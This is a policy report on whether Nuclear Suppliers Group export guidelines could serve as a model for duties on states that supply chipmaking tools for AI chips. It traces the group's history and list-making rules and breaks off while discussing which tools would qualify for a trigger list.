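# Nuclear Suppliers Group guidelines as a template for duties on chipmaking-tool suppliers

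## Why compare chipmaking tools with nuclear equipment?

The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) is a group of 48 governments that agree on guidelines for nuclear exports and apply them through their own laws. The guidelines set out which goods to control and what a buyer's government must accept before a sale goes ahead. Some writers on AI governance want similar rules for chipmaking tools, the machines that deposit material on silicon wafers and pattern, etch, clean and inspect them. Advanced AI runs on chips that nobody can make without these machines, and the firms that build the machines are mainly in the Netherlands, Japan and the United States.

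The proposal rests on the principle that a state whose firms supply a scarce means of producing a danger should owe duties about whom it supplies and on what terms. The danger is less definite for AI than for uranium, which can be made into a bomb. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes a concern among governments that future AI systems may help malicious actors make cyber-weapons and even biological weapons. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), addresses the risk of human extinction. Someone who doubts both dangers can still ask whether supplier rules would work, but will have less reason to want them.

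The duty falls on the seller's government partly because a seller can refuse a sale before any harm occurs, whereas inspections and sanctions mostly come later. But one seller's refusal achieves little if a competitor abroad takes the order, so the sellers have to agree among themselves.

### From ore to fuel or weapon

Natural uranium is almost entirely uranium-238, with only about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the lighter isotope that readily sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. Most power reactors need fuel with roughly 3 to 5 percent uranium-235, and weapon designers want something like 90 percent.

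Mills turn the mined ore into yellowcake, a uranium concentrate. A conversion plant turns the yellowcake into a gas, and an enrichment plant feeds the gas into centrifuges, cylinders that spin at very high speed. The heavier uranium-238 drifts towards the wall, which leaves the gas near the middle slightly richer in uranium-235. One centrifuge enriches the gas very little, so a plant links thousands of them and passes the gas from one to the next.

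This is the hard step because the two forms of uranium behave almost identically in chemical reactions, and the plant has only a small difference in weight to work with. It is also the sensitive step. A plant that makes reactor fuel can go on to make weapon material, and by the time uranium reaches reactor grade the plant has already done more than half of the separation work. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, note that enrichment capacity largely determines a state's "breakout time", the shortest time in which it could produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one weapon. (Plutonium from spent reactor fuel offers a second route to a bomb.)

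### What the treaty asks of sellers

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China. They promise not to hand over nuclear weapons or help others to acquire them, and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other parties promise never to acquire nuclear weapons, and in return they keep the right to peaceful nuclear energy, with access to foreign technology for it.

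The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks the promise through safeguards, a system of accounting, monitoring and inspection. Governments declare their nuclear material, and inspectors compare the records with what they find on site, relying on cameras and seals between visits. The IAEA can report that material is missing, but it has no power to stop a sale.

Article III.2 of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty bars parties from supplying a non-nuclear-weapon state, even for peaceful purposes, with nuclear material or with equipment "especially designed or prepared for the processing, use or production" of fissile material, unless the material comes under IAEA safeguards. The safeguards apply to the material rather than the equipment, so when a state sells a centrifuge, inspectors must be able to check the uranium processed in it. A literal counterpart for chips would allow the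 export of a lithography machine only if someone could check the chips it makes.

Article III.2 does not list the equipment it covers, and it binds only parties to the treaty. Suppliers began settling the details among themselves in the early 1970s, and the NSG grew out of meetings in 1975, the year after India tested a nuclear device.

Governments carry out such rules through export licences, which give official permission for particular exports. A company applies, and officials review the item, the buyer and the stated use before approving the sale, refusing it or attaching conditions. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026) stresses that each of its members decides on the applications it receives and that the group makes no collective licensing decisions.

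### From wafer to AI chip

An AI chip is a processor built for training or running large AI models in data centres. Making one starts with a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, which goes through hundreds of process steps on dozens of different machines in a chip factory, or fab. *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, an explainer from the AI policy think tank IAPS, gives these figures and puts equipment at 70 to 80 percent of the $10–20 billion cost of a new fab.

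A fab builds a circuit layer by layer, and much of the work is repeating the same steps. A deposition tool lays a thin film on the wafer, and another machine coats the film with a light-sensitive layer. A lithography machine then projects the circuit pattern onto that layer. Etching removes the film wherever the developed pattern leaves it uncovered. Inspection tools measure the result and look for defects, since an error in a lower layer can ruin everything built on top of it.

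Lithography limits how fine the pattern can be, and shorter wavelengths of light print smaller features. Immersion DUV (deep ultraviolet) machines use light of 193 nanometres and hold a film of water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. The newer EUV (extreme ultraviolet) machines use light of 13.5 nanometres. Air and glass absorb that light, so the machine works in a vacuum and steers the beam with mirrors. Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines, and one can cost nearly $400 million.

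The American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* slightly overstates the need for EUV by treating it as a requirement for printing modern AI chips. A fab can print a single layer in several passes on an immersion DUV machine, but this takes longer and causes more defects. IAPS notes that Chinese firms do make some AI chips with older equipment, though fewer and worse ones. A rule for EUV alone would therefore leave a gap. Some tools outside lithography are scarce too. According to CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal*, American companies are the exclusive or dominant suppliers in several other categories, including deposition, etching and process control.

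The toolmaking states already require licences for many of these machines. Under the American rules that IAPS describes, an exporter may need a licence because of the machine itself, because the buyer is on a restricted list, or because officials suspect that the buyer will make advanced AI chips. The Dutch government has blocked EUV sales to China since 2019.

Controls on chipmaking tools differ in purpose from nuclear controls. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, describes the rules of the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) and its sister groups for other weapons technologies as "country-agnostic". It contrasts them with American chip restrictions that aim both to hold back China's military and to preserve a technological lead. A commentary in Just Security calls for closer coordination among the toolmaking allies, but also with the aim of keeping equipment from China. The NSG model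 would add terms that any buyer could in principle meet.

### Tools, chips or models

Supplier duties could apply to chipmaking tools, the chips fabs make with them, or the models developers train on those chips.

Models are the hardest to control because a trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, that anyone who has the file can copy. Sastry and colleagues see no clear nuclear parallel to this. Knowing how a nuclear bomb works has often not been enough to build one, but a person with moderate expertise who obtains a model's weights can skip the enormous computation used to train it.

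Chips are physical goods that a government can keep from a buyer, but they are also small and numerous. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which at least hundreds of thousands have no known owner. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), a critical commentary, cites reports of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips into China.

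Chipmaking tools are far fewer and far larger than chips. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), a catalogue of possible interventions, lists restrictions on EUV machines among the measures that offer leverage "at an earlier stage of AI development". However, controls on tools don't affect chips that already exist, and a country without a fab can still buy chips or rent them over the internet. The controls are also blunt, because the same machines print processors for phones and laptops. Belfield repeats an estimate from early 2024 that the best AI chips made up less than 1 percent of all high-end chips. The share has probably risen since, but chipmaking tools are still far less specialized than a uranium centrifuge plant, which produces enriched uranium and very little else.

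This report considers the duties of suppliers when they sell chipmaking tools. Rules for chips and models matter here mainly as possible conditions of those sales.

### How the comparison developed

Comparisons between AI and nuclear technology are older than the interest in supply chains. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. The early ones often discussed the discovery of fission in 1938 and the failed 1940s plans for international control of the atom. Later ones turned to the NPT and the IAEA. Because inspectors would struggle to verify what software does, several authors focused on physical inputs, above all chips, which they treated as the counterpart of fissile material.

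Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) already extended the nuclear comparison to chipmaking tools. It sketched, expressly not as a policy suggestion, a system in which suppliers and fabs would report their stocks of cutting-edge chipmaking machines, much as states account for nuclear material, and inspectors would look for undeclared machines. It dealt with verification but not the terms of sale.

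Sastry and colleagues made an early version of the supply comparison in an appendix to their paper. Mining turns ore into yellowcake, and enrichment turns yellowcake into low- or high-enriched uranium. Similarly, fabrication turns raw materials into chips, and training uses chips to produce a model below or above some level of capability. Each process is slow, expensive and open to monitoring. The appendix also lists weaknesses in the comparison, including that chips emit no radiation for a border detector to pick up and that a capable model has a much wider range of uses than enriched uranium.

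Two of that paper's co-authors then took the idea further. O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) modelled a programme for the United States and its allies on President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech. The programme combines regulation at home, shared benefits and, as Hatz summarises it, coordinated limits on essential inputs for states that stay outside. Belfield proposed a Secure Chips Agreement along the lines of the NPT, covering the best AI chips and the very advanced equipment that makes them. Because the three works have overlapping authors, the fact that they all make the comparison is weaker evidence for it than it may seem.

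Chipmaking tools remain a minor theme in writing on AI governance. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight detailed proposals for international AI agreements. Seven include a register of where chips are, three include export controls on AI chips, and only two include export controls on fab equipment. Those two are the draft treaty on superintelligence and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), which names the NPT and the IAEA among its models. The direct comparison of advanced lithography with enrichment technology appears in one sentence of *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026). Ansari calls the parallel suggestive but imperfect and adds that two earlier writers on nuclear lessons, one of them Baker, had not drawn it.

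The NSG has different rules for different kinds of equipment, so the choice of comparison matters. Its trigger list covers items made for nuclear use, whose export triggers a requirement for safeguards. Its dual-use list covers industrial goods that also have an important nuclear use. Which list is the closer comparison for a chipmaking tool depends on how one views the chips it makes.

| If the AI chip is like... | ...then a chipmaking tool is like... | NSG treatment of that equipment |
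|---|---|---|
| Yellowcake, with training as enrichment (main comparison in Sastry and colleagues) | Mining and milling equipment | On neither list as such |
| A centrifuge, with the data centre as the enrichment plant (a footnote in Sastry and colleagues) | A machine tool for making centrifuge parts | Dual-use list |
| Fissile material (common in the works Hatz reviews) | Enrichment equipment (Ansari) | Trigger list, with extra caution |

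The centrifuge version describes the physical process most accurately, since a chip does the work rather than being worked on. The case for strict supplier duties relies on the comparison in the last row. That comparison is fair in that making the chip, like enriching the uranium, is the step few can manage, but it is poor in that highly enriched uranium is most of the way to a weapon and a crate of AI chips is not.

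AI Frontiers rejects all comparisons between AI controls and nuclear controls. It describes the nuclear regime as "essentially an export cartel", which works only while its members control something outsiders cannot get elsewhere, and argues that AI has no input as excludable as plutonium or enriched uranium. It adds that chips leak past controls and that the present suppliers will not keep their lead. Leakage is a good argument against chip controls, but not against controls on EUV machines, which IAPS says have stayed out of China entirely. The commentary also attributes nuclear scarcity to materials, when much of the suppliers' leverage comes from equipment. Uranium ore is fairly common, but most countries lack the plant to enrich it. That leverage was never permanent either, since thirteen states could enrich uranium by 2007.

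## Why did nuclear suppliers organise after India's 1974 test?

On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device under the Rajasthan desert. The plutonium came from CIRUS, a research reactor that Canada had supplied as aid and that used heavy water from the United States. IAEA inspectors had no right to check what India did with the plutonium. The test persuaded the main nuclear exporters to agree on common terms of sale, but it took them until 1992 to adopt the rule that most of them had wanted in 1975.

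### A reactor supplied on a promise

Canada offered the reactor in April 1956 under the Colombo Plan, an aid programme for Asia. According to the summary in Nonproarchive's *CIRUS Reactor* (1956), India would provide the site and local labour, Canada would pay for design and manufacture, and India would use the reactor only for peaceful purposes. The IAEA did not exist until the following year, and the two governments left the fuel arrangements for later.

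Canada had little bargaining power left by the time it settled those arrangements with India. A Canadian diplomat showed the terms in confidence to an American official, who described them in the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1960). India's own atomic energy commission would keep the records and count the fuel once a year. Canada could ask for a joint audit only of plutonium made from Canadian fuel, and both governments recognised that nobody could tell this apart from plutonium made from Indian fuel in the same reactor. The American replied that he thought "the Canadians had no safeguards". The diplomat privately agreed that the terms were bad, but explained that India would otherwise have finished the reactor alone, and that Canada feared for its prestige if the reactor then failed.

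As a reactor like CIRUS runs, some of the uranium-238 in its fuel absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium. A reprocessing plant can then chemically separate the plutonium from the spent fuel, and India had such a plant from the mid-1960s.

The United States had relied on a promise too. *Indian Nuclear Explosion*, written by the American diplomat Schneider (1974) on the day of the test, reports that India had agreed in 1956 to use the heavy water only for peaceful purposes, including research. Washington warned India in 1970 that it would not count any nuclear explosive as peaceful. India disagreed, and described its test as a "peaceful nuclear explosion". The Carnegie Endowment (2006) calls this cheating and notes that India now admits it tested a weapon design. The charge seems fair, but the suppliers had made cheating easy by leaving "peaceful" undefined and having no inspectors to count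 the plutonium. A toolmaking state that accepted a buyer's promise of "civilian use" would have the same two problems.

### Why the Zangger Committee was not enough

Nuclear exporters had tried to coordinate before India's 1974 test. *Finally a functional regime* (Stewart 2025), a study of newly opened British archives, traces the first attempt to the 1960s, when India sought a power reactor and the United States convened the Western suppliers. The suppliers came to understand the problem better but agreed on no common controls. France in particular insisted on deciding each sale for itself.

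A second group met in Vienna from 1971 to 1974 under a Swiss professor, Claude Zangger. The Zangger Committee (2000) describes its founders as fifteen states that wanted to settle what Article III.2 of the NPT covered in a way that kept commercial competition fair. They drew up the first trigger list. A buyer outside the NPT could import the listed items on three conditions: it could not divert the nuclear material to explosives, it had to accept IAEA safeguards on the import and on material that the import processed or produced, and it could re-export the item only to countries that also accepted safeguards on it.

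Those conditions would have put CIRUS under inspection, but they did not bind every supplier. France had refused to sign the NPT, so it stayed out of the committee that interpreted it. In March 1974, two months before the Indian test, American officials warned that members might drop the rules if they expected France to sell the same goods without safeguards, according to the National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014). The committee's list also left out technology, meaning the know-how to build and run a plant.

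Charles Van Doren, an American arms control official, later told the British that it might have been wiser not to tie the committee's conclusions to the NPT. Exporters could then have accepted the same conditions without accepting the treaty.

### Kissinger's initiative and the price of French participation

Henry Kissinger, the US Secretary of State, decided at a staff meeting on 2 August 1974 to approach Moscow and Paris about joint export rules, though he did not want the United States "charging around the world, like Don Quixote", over a danger that would threaten many other countries first. His advisers proposed either a large public conference or a discreet meeting of the most advanced nuclear exporters, and he chose the discreet meeting. The United States invited Britain, Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union and West Germany.

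The American proposal had five points. Suppliers would sell only under peaceful-use agreements and with IAEA safeguards. They would show special restraint over enrichment and reprocessing, require buyers to protect nuclear material from theft, and consider stricter terms for regions where a sale might add to the risk of conflict.

The meeting depended on France. West Germany would come only if all the key suppliers did, and American officials thought Japan unlikely to join without the French. French diplomats worried about belonging to a "cartel" of nuclear haves, and about being alone in a meeting of governments that wanted more than they did. But France also had reasons to take part, since it did not want more countries to acquire nuclear weapons and it bought highly enriched uranium from the United States.

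The French foreign minister asked for assurances that the group would decide by consensus, that no decision would apply to contracts already signed, and that the meetings would stay confidential. Kissinger agreed to all three, and the seven governments met in London on 25 April 1975. The NSG therefore dates its founding to 1975, though some accounts give 1974, the year of the American proposal. The agreement brought France in but gave every member a veto. French officials predicted that the group would end up with the least common denominator, and George Vest, who handled the talks for Kissinger, answered that this was the nature of such activities.

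### What the seven agreed, and what they could not

The suppliers agreed on most of the guidelines within seven months. Their trigger list started from the Zangger Committee's and added technology, including the know-how for running a centrifuge plant. A buyer's government had to rule out nuclear explosives, protect what it imported, accept safeguards on it and give assurances about passing it to a third country. It could not use an imported plant to enrich uranium beyond 20 percent without the supplier's consent. The suppliers also promised one another to restrain sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology. The United States had wanted suppliers to take part in running such plants abroad too, but the others accepted this only as a suggestion.

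The terms applied only to buyers without recognised nuclear weapons, which suited the suppliers that had them. Stewart found that Britain entered the talks with the stated aim of protecting its status as a nuclear-weapon state.

The main dispute was over full-scope safeguards, which cover all of a country's nuclear material and activities. Canada, which had supplied the CIRUS reactor, pressed hardest to make them a condition of supply. Under the narrower alternative, a country could import one reactor under inspection and run another without inspection. In the summer of 1975, the British estimated that four of the seven governments supported the full-scope rule and that two more would accept it if France did.

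France rejected the rule Canada wanted. French officials regarded it as "tantamount to imposing NPT obligations" on buyers, when France itself had rejected the treaty as discriminatory. They also opposed creating a nuclear version of CoCom, the Western allies' committee on trade with the Communist bloc, in which each member could veto the others' exports. But they were willing to harmonise rules so that no supplier could win orders by offering laxer terms, which was a real concession for a government that had always decided such sales alone.

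In August 1975 the British explored a way round the problem that they called "contamination". If safeguarded material passed through a facility, that facility would come under safeguards too. Inspection would spread through a country's nuclear industry along with the material, without the buyer ever having to agree to inspection of everything. The scheme was partly a bargaining move. A letter that Stewart quotes expresses the hope that the French would dislike contamination almost as much as full-scope safeguards, and would accept a compromise that required full-scope safeguards only for buyers of sensitive technology.

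The French replied with a weaker version of full-scope safeguards, which would cover any material that an exported facility produced. A country could still build a separate plant, feed it with its own uranium and keep inspectors out, although the French argued that their version would have much the same effect in practice. The British compromise satisfied nobody. Kissinger refused to side with Canada for fear of losing France, even though the first US proposal had included the substance of full-scope safeguards. In late November France accepted guidelines that left out full-scope safeguards and promised only to consider them again.

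The group also discussed "grey area" goods, the industrial items now called dual-use, but did not negotiate controls on them at the time. It did not set up a standing body either. Britain wanted a permanent arrangement, perhaps in Vienna near the IAEA, but France had said from the start that it would not agree to new institutions.

The group admitted eight more European states, from both sides of the Cold War, but did not invite Australia, because inviting one uranium exporter would have meant inviting South Africa, Niger and Gabon as well. Members also discussed admitting customers, possibly including India and Pakistan, but reached no decision. Press leaks fed suspicion in developing countries that the suppliers were running a secret cartel. The members decided in September 1977 to publish the guidelines, partly to answer this suspicion and partly because companies needed to know the rules.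 Fifteen governments sent them to the IAEA in January 1978, and the agency released them the next month (IAEA 1978).

### Why the meetings stopped

The September 1977 meeting was the last full one until 1991. Stewart attributes the gap to France's refusal of full-scope safeguards, but his own evidence shows that France was not solely responsible.

Jimmy Carter became president in January 1977 and, unlike Kissinger, had his diplomats lobby for the full-scope rule. France and West Germany opposed it. French officials talked of leaving the group, or of blocking further meetings on the ground that its work was finished. Carter's chief concern, however, was reprocessing. The United States had pressed France to cancel the sale of a reprocessing plant to Pakistan, and it now proposed a long international study of nuclear fuel cycles. Joseph Nye, the official in charge, reported opposition to another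 suppliers' meeting before the study ended. In September 1977, though, the United States was still pressing France to let the group's work continue. Nye told Stewart decades later that the study had kicked the full-scope question "into the long grass".

France warned that a new meeting would revive the old complaints about suppliers ganging up, but in 1978 it told Britain that it would not block one if the others generally wanted it. West Germany, Britain and the Soviet Union had all favoured carrying on. So the French veto explains why the members could not adopt full-scope safeguards, but not why they stopped discussing everything else. Stewart thinks Washington felt it had pushed France as far as it could, and hoped the study would build agreement on reprocessing before the suppliers took it up again.

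### Pakistan's inverters

By then Pakistan was building a centrifuge plant, using designs that the engineer A. Q. Khan had taken from the European enrichment company Urenco. For much of the equipment, Pakistani agents avoided items on the trigger list and bought ordinary industrial goods instead.

Inverters, which control a motor's speed by changing the frequency of its electric current, were one example. Lifts and many factory machines use them. Centrifuge motors need an unusually high frequency, so the British inferred from an order for high-frequency inverters that Pakistan was probably building centrifuges.

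Britain had indications of such purchases as early as 1976 but could not simply stop them. In July 1978 a minister told Parliament that even equipment specially designed for centrifuges had not needed an export licence when a German firm bought inverters for Pakistan (Hansard, 1978). By July 1978 such equipment did need a licence, but inverters in general still did not, and the British branch of the American company Emerson Electric had a further order to fill. Nonproarchive's *Page 130 from FCO 372113* (2023) describes a press report that Emerson had refused to give up a £1.25 million contract for 12 large inverters.

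The Department of Trade doubted that a control would work and worried that it would harm legitimate trade. It relented in October, and from 9 November 1978 exporters needed a licence for inverters with an output of 600 to 2,000 hertz. Some of the inverters had already been shipped by then, and Frank Allaun, the MP who had pursued the matter, put the share at a third of the order in a question recorded in Hansard (1979).

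In a note described in Nonproarchive's *Pages 99-105 from FCO 372113* (2023), officials pointed out that the British manufacturer would lose a sale for nothing if Pakistan placed the order elsewhere. Britain had no suppliers' meeting to go to, so it had to ask governments one at a time. It started with five whose firms were known to make inverters (the United States, West Germany, the Netherlands, France and Switzerland), then went on to six whose firms probably could. It left out a third group, which included the Soviet Union, China, India and Pakistan. Officials feared that Moscow might use the information to win favour with Pakistan.

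The replies varied. The Wilson Center's *U.S. and British Combined to Delay Pakistani Nuclear Weapons Program in 1978-1981* cites American cables showing that Spain cooperated readily but Sweden hesitated over goods outside the trigger list. A West German diplomat said he was confident in his country's controls, although Pakistan had already bought a good deal of dual-use technology there. The United States ran a parallel campaign and by August 1981 had made about 300 formal requests to governments to stop particular sales. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency said the resulting controls had delayed Pakistan's enrichment programme by two years, but it was judging its own work. The CIA had warned in December 1978 that Pakistan might still obtain the main parts it lacked.

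Stewart argues that the NSG would probably have coordinated controls on such goods if it had gone on meeting. *UK Inquiry on Exports of Inverters to Pakistan*, a State Department memorandum (Locke 1978), gives this some support by linking the inverters to a "gray area" item that the United States already wanted on the group's agenda. But the group was still meeting in 1976 and 1977, when Britain had its first indications, and Britain took until late 1978 to change its law. Even with regular meetings, the controls would probably have come too late for the first shipments. The lack of a forum did more harm through the 1980s, as governments adopted controls one by one and left gaps between them. In 1981 Britain tried the Zangger Committee instead, but it could deal only with items made specially for nuclear use.

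### Iraq, France and the agreements of 1992

Iraq showed that Pakistan's method would work even for an NPT party with safeguards on all its declared material. Iraq secretly bought dual-use goods that the guidelines did not cover and, according to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's current account, which does not name the country, used them to make trigger-list items itself.

Judging by the dates, the NSG's return to meeting appears to have been a gradual process, although most accounts, including Stewart's, treat the discovery of Iraq's programme as the main reason for it. A committee at the 1990 NPT review conference had already called on suppliers to require full-scope safeguards and to coordinate their controls on goods outside the treaty's terms. The Netherlands hosted the first new meeting in The Hague in early March 1991, days after the Gulf War ended, but inspectors uncovered most of the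 Iraqi programme only from that summer. Carlton Thorne, who chaired the working group on dual-use goods, later denied that Iraq had suddenly revealed the problem, but he credited the war with winning the support that allowed early agreement.

Agreement on the full-scope rule followed a change in French policy. The rule would not have stopped Iraq, which already had such safeguards. By March 1991 France had indicated that it was ready to accept the rule. In June it announced that it would join the NPT, and it did so in August 1992. The end of the Cold War had weakened the case for standing apart, and after Iraq France wanted credibility for its own disarmament proposals. Most other members, including the United States and Germany, had meanwhile adopted some form of the rule in their national policies, so little disagreement remained.

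Agreeing on rules for dual-use goods took more work, because members had commercial interests in many of the items. The British Ministry of Defence also worried that other suppliers might apply the new rules to nuclear-weapon states and so hamper purchases for Britain's own weapons. The working group met four times in nine months and reached consensus early in 1992.

Twenty-seven countries approved the results in Warsaw on 3 April. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *1992 Public statement Warsaw* (1992) announced controls on about 65 dual-use items and a common policy of requiring full-scope safeguards for significant new nuclear exports. Members also agreed to meet regularly and to notify one another when they refused a dual-use sale, so that the buyer could not quietly go to another supplier. Japan offered to be the point of contact.

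The IAEA's *Statement on Full-Scope Safeguards* (1992) set out two exceptions to the new rule. Suppliers could still provide items essential to the safety of existing plants, if those plants were under safeguards, and the rule did not apply to existing agreements and contracts. The members agreed to nothing on enrichment and reprocessing technology beyond the restraint they had promised in 1975.

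### What this suggests for toolmaking states

France held up the central rule for some fifteen years, even though most other suppliers wanted it. West Germany also opposed the rule in 1977, but German officials had followed France's lead before and might have done so again if France had accepted it. A group of toolmaking states that decided by consensus would risk the same kind of delay. Because only a Dutch company makes EUV machines, no other supplier could undercut a strict Dutch rule on them, but the other states could not restrict their sale without Dutch consent.

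In 1977, the nuclear suppliers let a deadlock over one question end their meetings, which left them no regular place to deal with inverters or whatever Pakistan tried to buy next. The states that make chipmaking tools could avoid this mistake more easily than they could avoid a veto. Even if they disagree about what to demand of buyers, they can still tell one another about suspicious orders. They can also keep their agreement separate from any treaty on AI, so a supplier that rejects the treaty can still accept the export rules.

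Crises helped bring about both rounds of nuclear reform by making governments willing to act on existing proposals. Officials had already identified the gaps. They knew about France in March 1974 and about grey-area goods before the meetings stopped. Toolmaking states may have to wait longer for such a push. India's test was obvious to everyone, and officials quickly traced the plutonium to its source reactor. If someone used an AI system to cause a disaster, investigators might never learn which machines had made the chips.

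Waiting to set conditions also leaves gaps that later rules may not close. Canada failed to get proper safeguards on CIRUS once it had committed to the project, France joined the talks only on condition that its signed contracts were left unchanged, and the 1992 policy again exempted existing contracts. Chipmaking tools last for years, and toolmakers have already sold a great many without such conditions. New supplier rules that followed the nuclear pattern would exempt those machines.

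## How does an item get onto a control list, and which chipmaking tools would qualify?

Exporters and customs officers need to know which goods a supplier rule covers. The NSG keeps two lists of controlled goods, the trigger list and the dual-use list, and applies a different test for each. Almost no chipmaking tool would pass a strict version of the trigger-list test, but many would pass the dual-use test.

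### The two tests

An item belongs on the trigger list if it is "especially designed or prepared" for processing, using or producing fissile material. The Zangger Committee has interpreted this phrase from the NPT mostly by describing equipment in more and more detail (Zangger Committee paper in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026*, 2026). The Nuclear Suppliers Group calls its own trigger list illustrative, meaning its entries are examples of what passes the test. For reactors, each government keeps the right to apply the rules to parts that aren't listed.

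The dual-use list covers only the items its entries describe. Members word the entries narrowly, with measurable limits, to cover only goods that are "significant" and "controllable". A significant item is presumably one that could make a major contribution to a weapons programme, since the guidelines describe their target goods that way. A controllable item would be one that officials can recognise and suppliers can keep from a buyer.

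Being specialised is not enough to put an item on the trigger list. Machines for assembling centrifuge rotors have hardly any other use, yet they are on the dual-use list, apparently because they help make the centrifuge but never handle uranium.

### The same device on both lists

Inverters of the kind Pakistan bought in the 1970s, also called frequency changers, now appear on both lists. The trigger-list entry in the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *NSG Part 1 Guidelines* (2023) covers frequency changers especially designed or prepared to drive centrifuge motors, if they deliver multiphase current at 600 hertz or more and control the frequency to better than 0.2 percent. The dual-use entry, in the group's *Guidelines for Transfers of Nuclear-Related Dual-Use Equipment, Materials, Software, and Related Technology* (2023), has the same two thresholds and adds a minimum power of 40 volt-amperes.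 It covers any such device that can drive a motor, whatever purpose the manufacturer designed it for.

An official can measure a frequency on a test bench but has to infer a product's purpose from drawings, orders and correspondence. The dual-use entry therefore closes the gap that Pakistan used, since a supplier can no longer avoid the rule by selling a general-purpose product. However, makers of ordinary factory equipment then need licences too. Members reduce this burden with exemptions. For example, the entry on machine tools leaves out machines that can make only gears or crankshafts, and the entry on induction furnaces leaves out furnaces designed for semiconductor wafers.

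Numerical limits also need an agreed measurement method. A lathe that can machine parts more than 35 millimetres across is on the dual-use list if it can position its tool to better than 6 micrometres. Testers must keep the lathe and their instruments at the same temperature for 12 hours beforehand, and must include any software correction the builder will export with it. A builder can instead declare one figure for a whole model, based on the average of five machines. If that figure falls just outside the limit, the builder should have to confirm it every eighteen months. A limit on chipmaking tools would need similar rules, because toolmakers improve their machines over time and would otherwise be the only judges of the machines' performance.

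### Parts, know-how and unlisted goods

A buyer could try to evade a list by ordering a machine in pieces. Both sets of guidelines warn against this, but also say that suppliers are still seeking a workable definition of a component part. Many entries avoid the problem by naming the important parts, such as a centrifuge's bearings. Under the dual-use list, an unlisted machine also needs a licence if a listed component is its principal element and the buyer could feasibly remove it.

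Technology means the specific information needed to develop, produce or use a listed item, including blueprints, training and advice. Governments should control it as strictly as the item itself, as far as their laws allow. When they approve a dual-use item, they also approve the minimum know-how for installing, running and repairing it. The controls do not apply to basic scientific research or information in the public domain. Under the same rules for chipmaking tools, anyone could share published papers on EUV light sources, but ASML would need permission to hand over its assembly drawings.

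Software follows much the same principles, but the dual-use list also covers code that unlocks a controlled level of performance. If a manufacturer sells a frequency changer with a software cap that keeps it below 600 hertz, the device stays off the list, but the code that removes the cap is on it.

No list can include everything a weapons programme might buy. In 2004 the NSG added a catch-all control for unlisted items. Under it, governments should require a licence if an item is or may be intended for use in connection with a "nuclear explosive activity". This is narrower than the rule for listed dual-use goods, which also covers fuel-cycle plants that are not under safeguards.

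Governments differ on how much an exporter has to know before the catch-all applies. EU law lets each member state extend it to cases where the exporter has grounds for suspicion. Italy, Austria and Sweden have done so, according to a notice in the Official Journal of the European Union (2026), but Germany, France and the Netherlands have not. The Dutch government can still require a licence by warning a company about a particular sale. The EU's catch-all covers weapons of mass destruction and certain military uses, so it would not obviously apply to tools sold to a fab that makes AI chips for a commercial developer. Toolmaking states that wanted a catch-all for AI would first have to agree on which uses of AI chips they want to prevent.

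### How members revise the lists

In 2013 the NSG finished a three-year review of both lists, which produced 54 amendments, and set up a Technical Experts Group to keep them up to date. The experts can consider whether to add or delete entries, whether a numerical limit is obsolete, and whether a new technology needs an entry. They only make recommendations, and all 48 governments must agree to any change. Members have deleted several entries from the dual-use list, which marks their numbers as no longer used.

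The Nuclear Suppliers Group posts agreed changes to its control lists on its website after each annual meeting. In 2023 it also published tables explaining the reasons for the changes, according to its *NSG Part 1 & 2 Control Lists Updated* (2023). Every three years it sends the accumulated changes to the IAEA for official publication. The IAEA published the latest revisions, covering decisions from 2023, 2024 and 2025, on 21 April 2026. As an example, the group cites a 2025 change to the entry for turboexpanders, which cool gas by letting it expand and can be used to produce heavy water. Members narrowed the range of outlet temperatures to match how the machines actually operate and added helium to the gases covered.

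Each government decides whether to act on the annual notice or wait for the IAEA's version, and changing national law can take even longer. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Regulations Revised to Reflect Nuclear Group Changes* describes a single American rule that implemented changes agreed in June 2019 and June 2022. Some of the 2019 changes therefore took at least three years to enter American regulations.

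Such delays would do more harm with chipmaking tools, which change faster than centrifuges. The United States issued major rules on these tools in October 2022 and revised them a year later. In September 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Control List Additions and Revisions* added more semiconductor items to match controls that US partners had already adopted. The toolmaking states also belong to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a wider export control group whose list includes chipmaking tools. But it too decides by consensus, and IAPS notes that Russia's membership limits what it can add. A smaller group could revise its list faster, provided its members put the changes into national law at about the same time.

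### Would any chipmaking tool belong on a trigger list?

Which chipmaking tools would qualify depends on what takes the place of fissile material. If it is the AI chip, a tool would qualify only if it was designed especially for making AI chips. The list would be nearly empty, because fabs use the same machines to make other processors.

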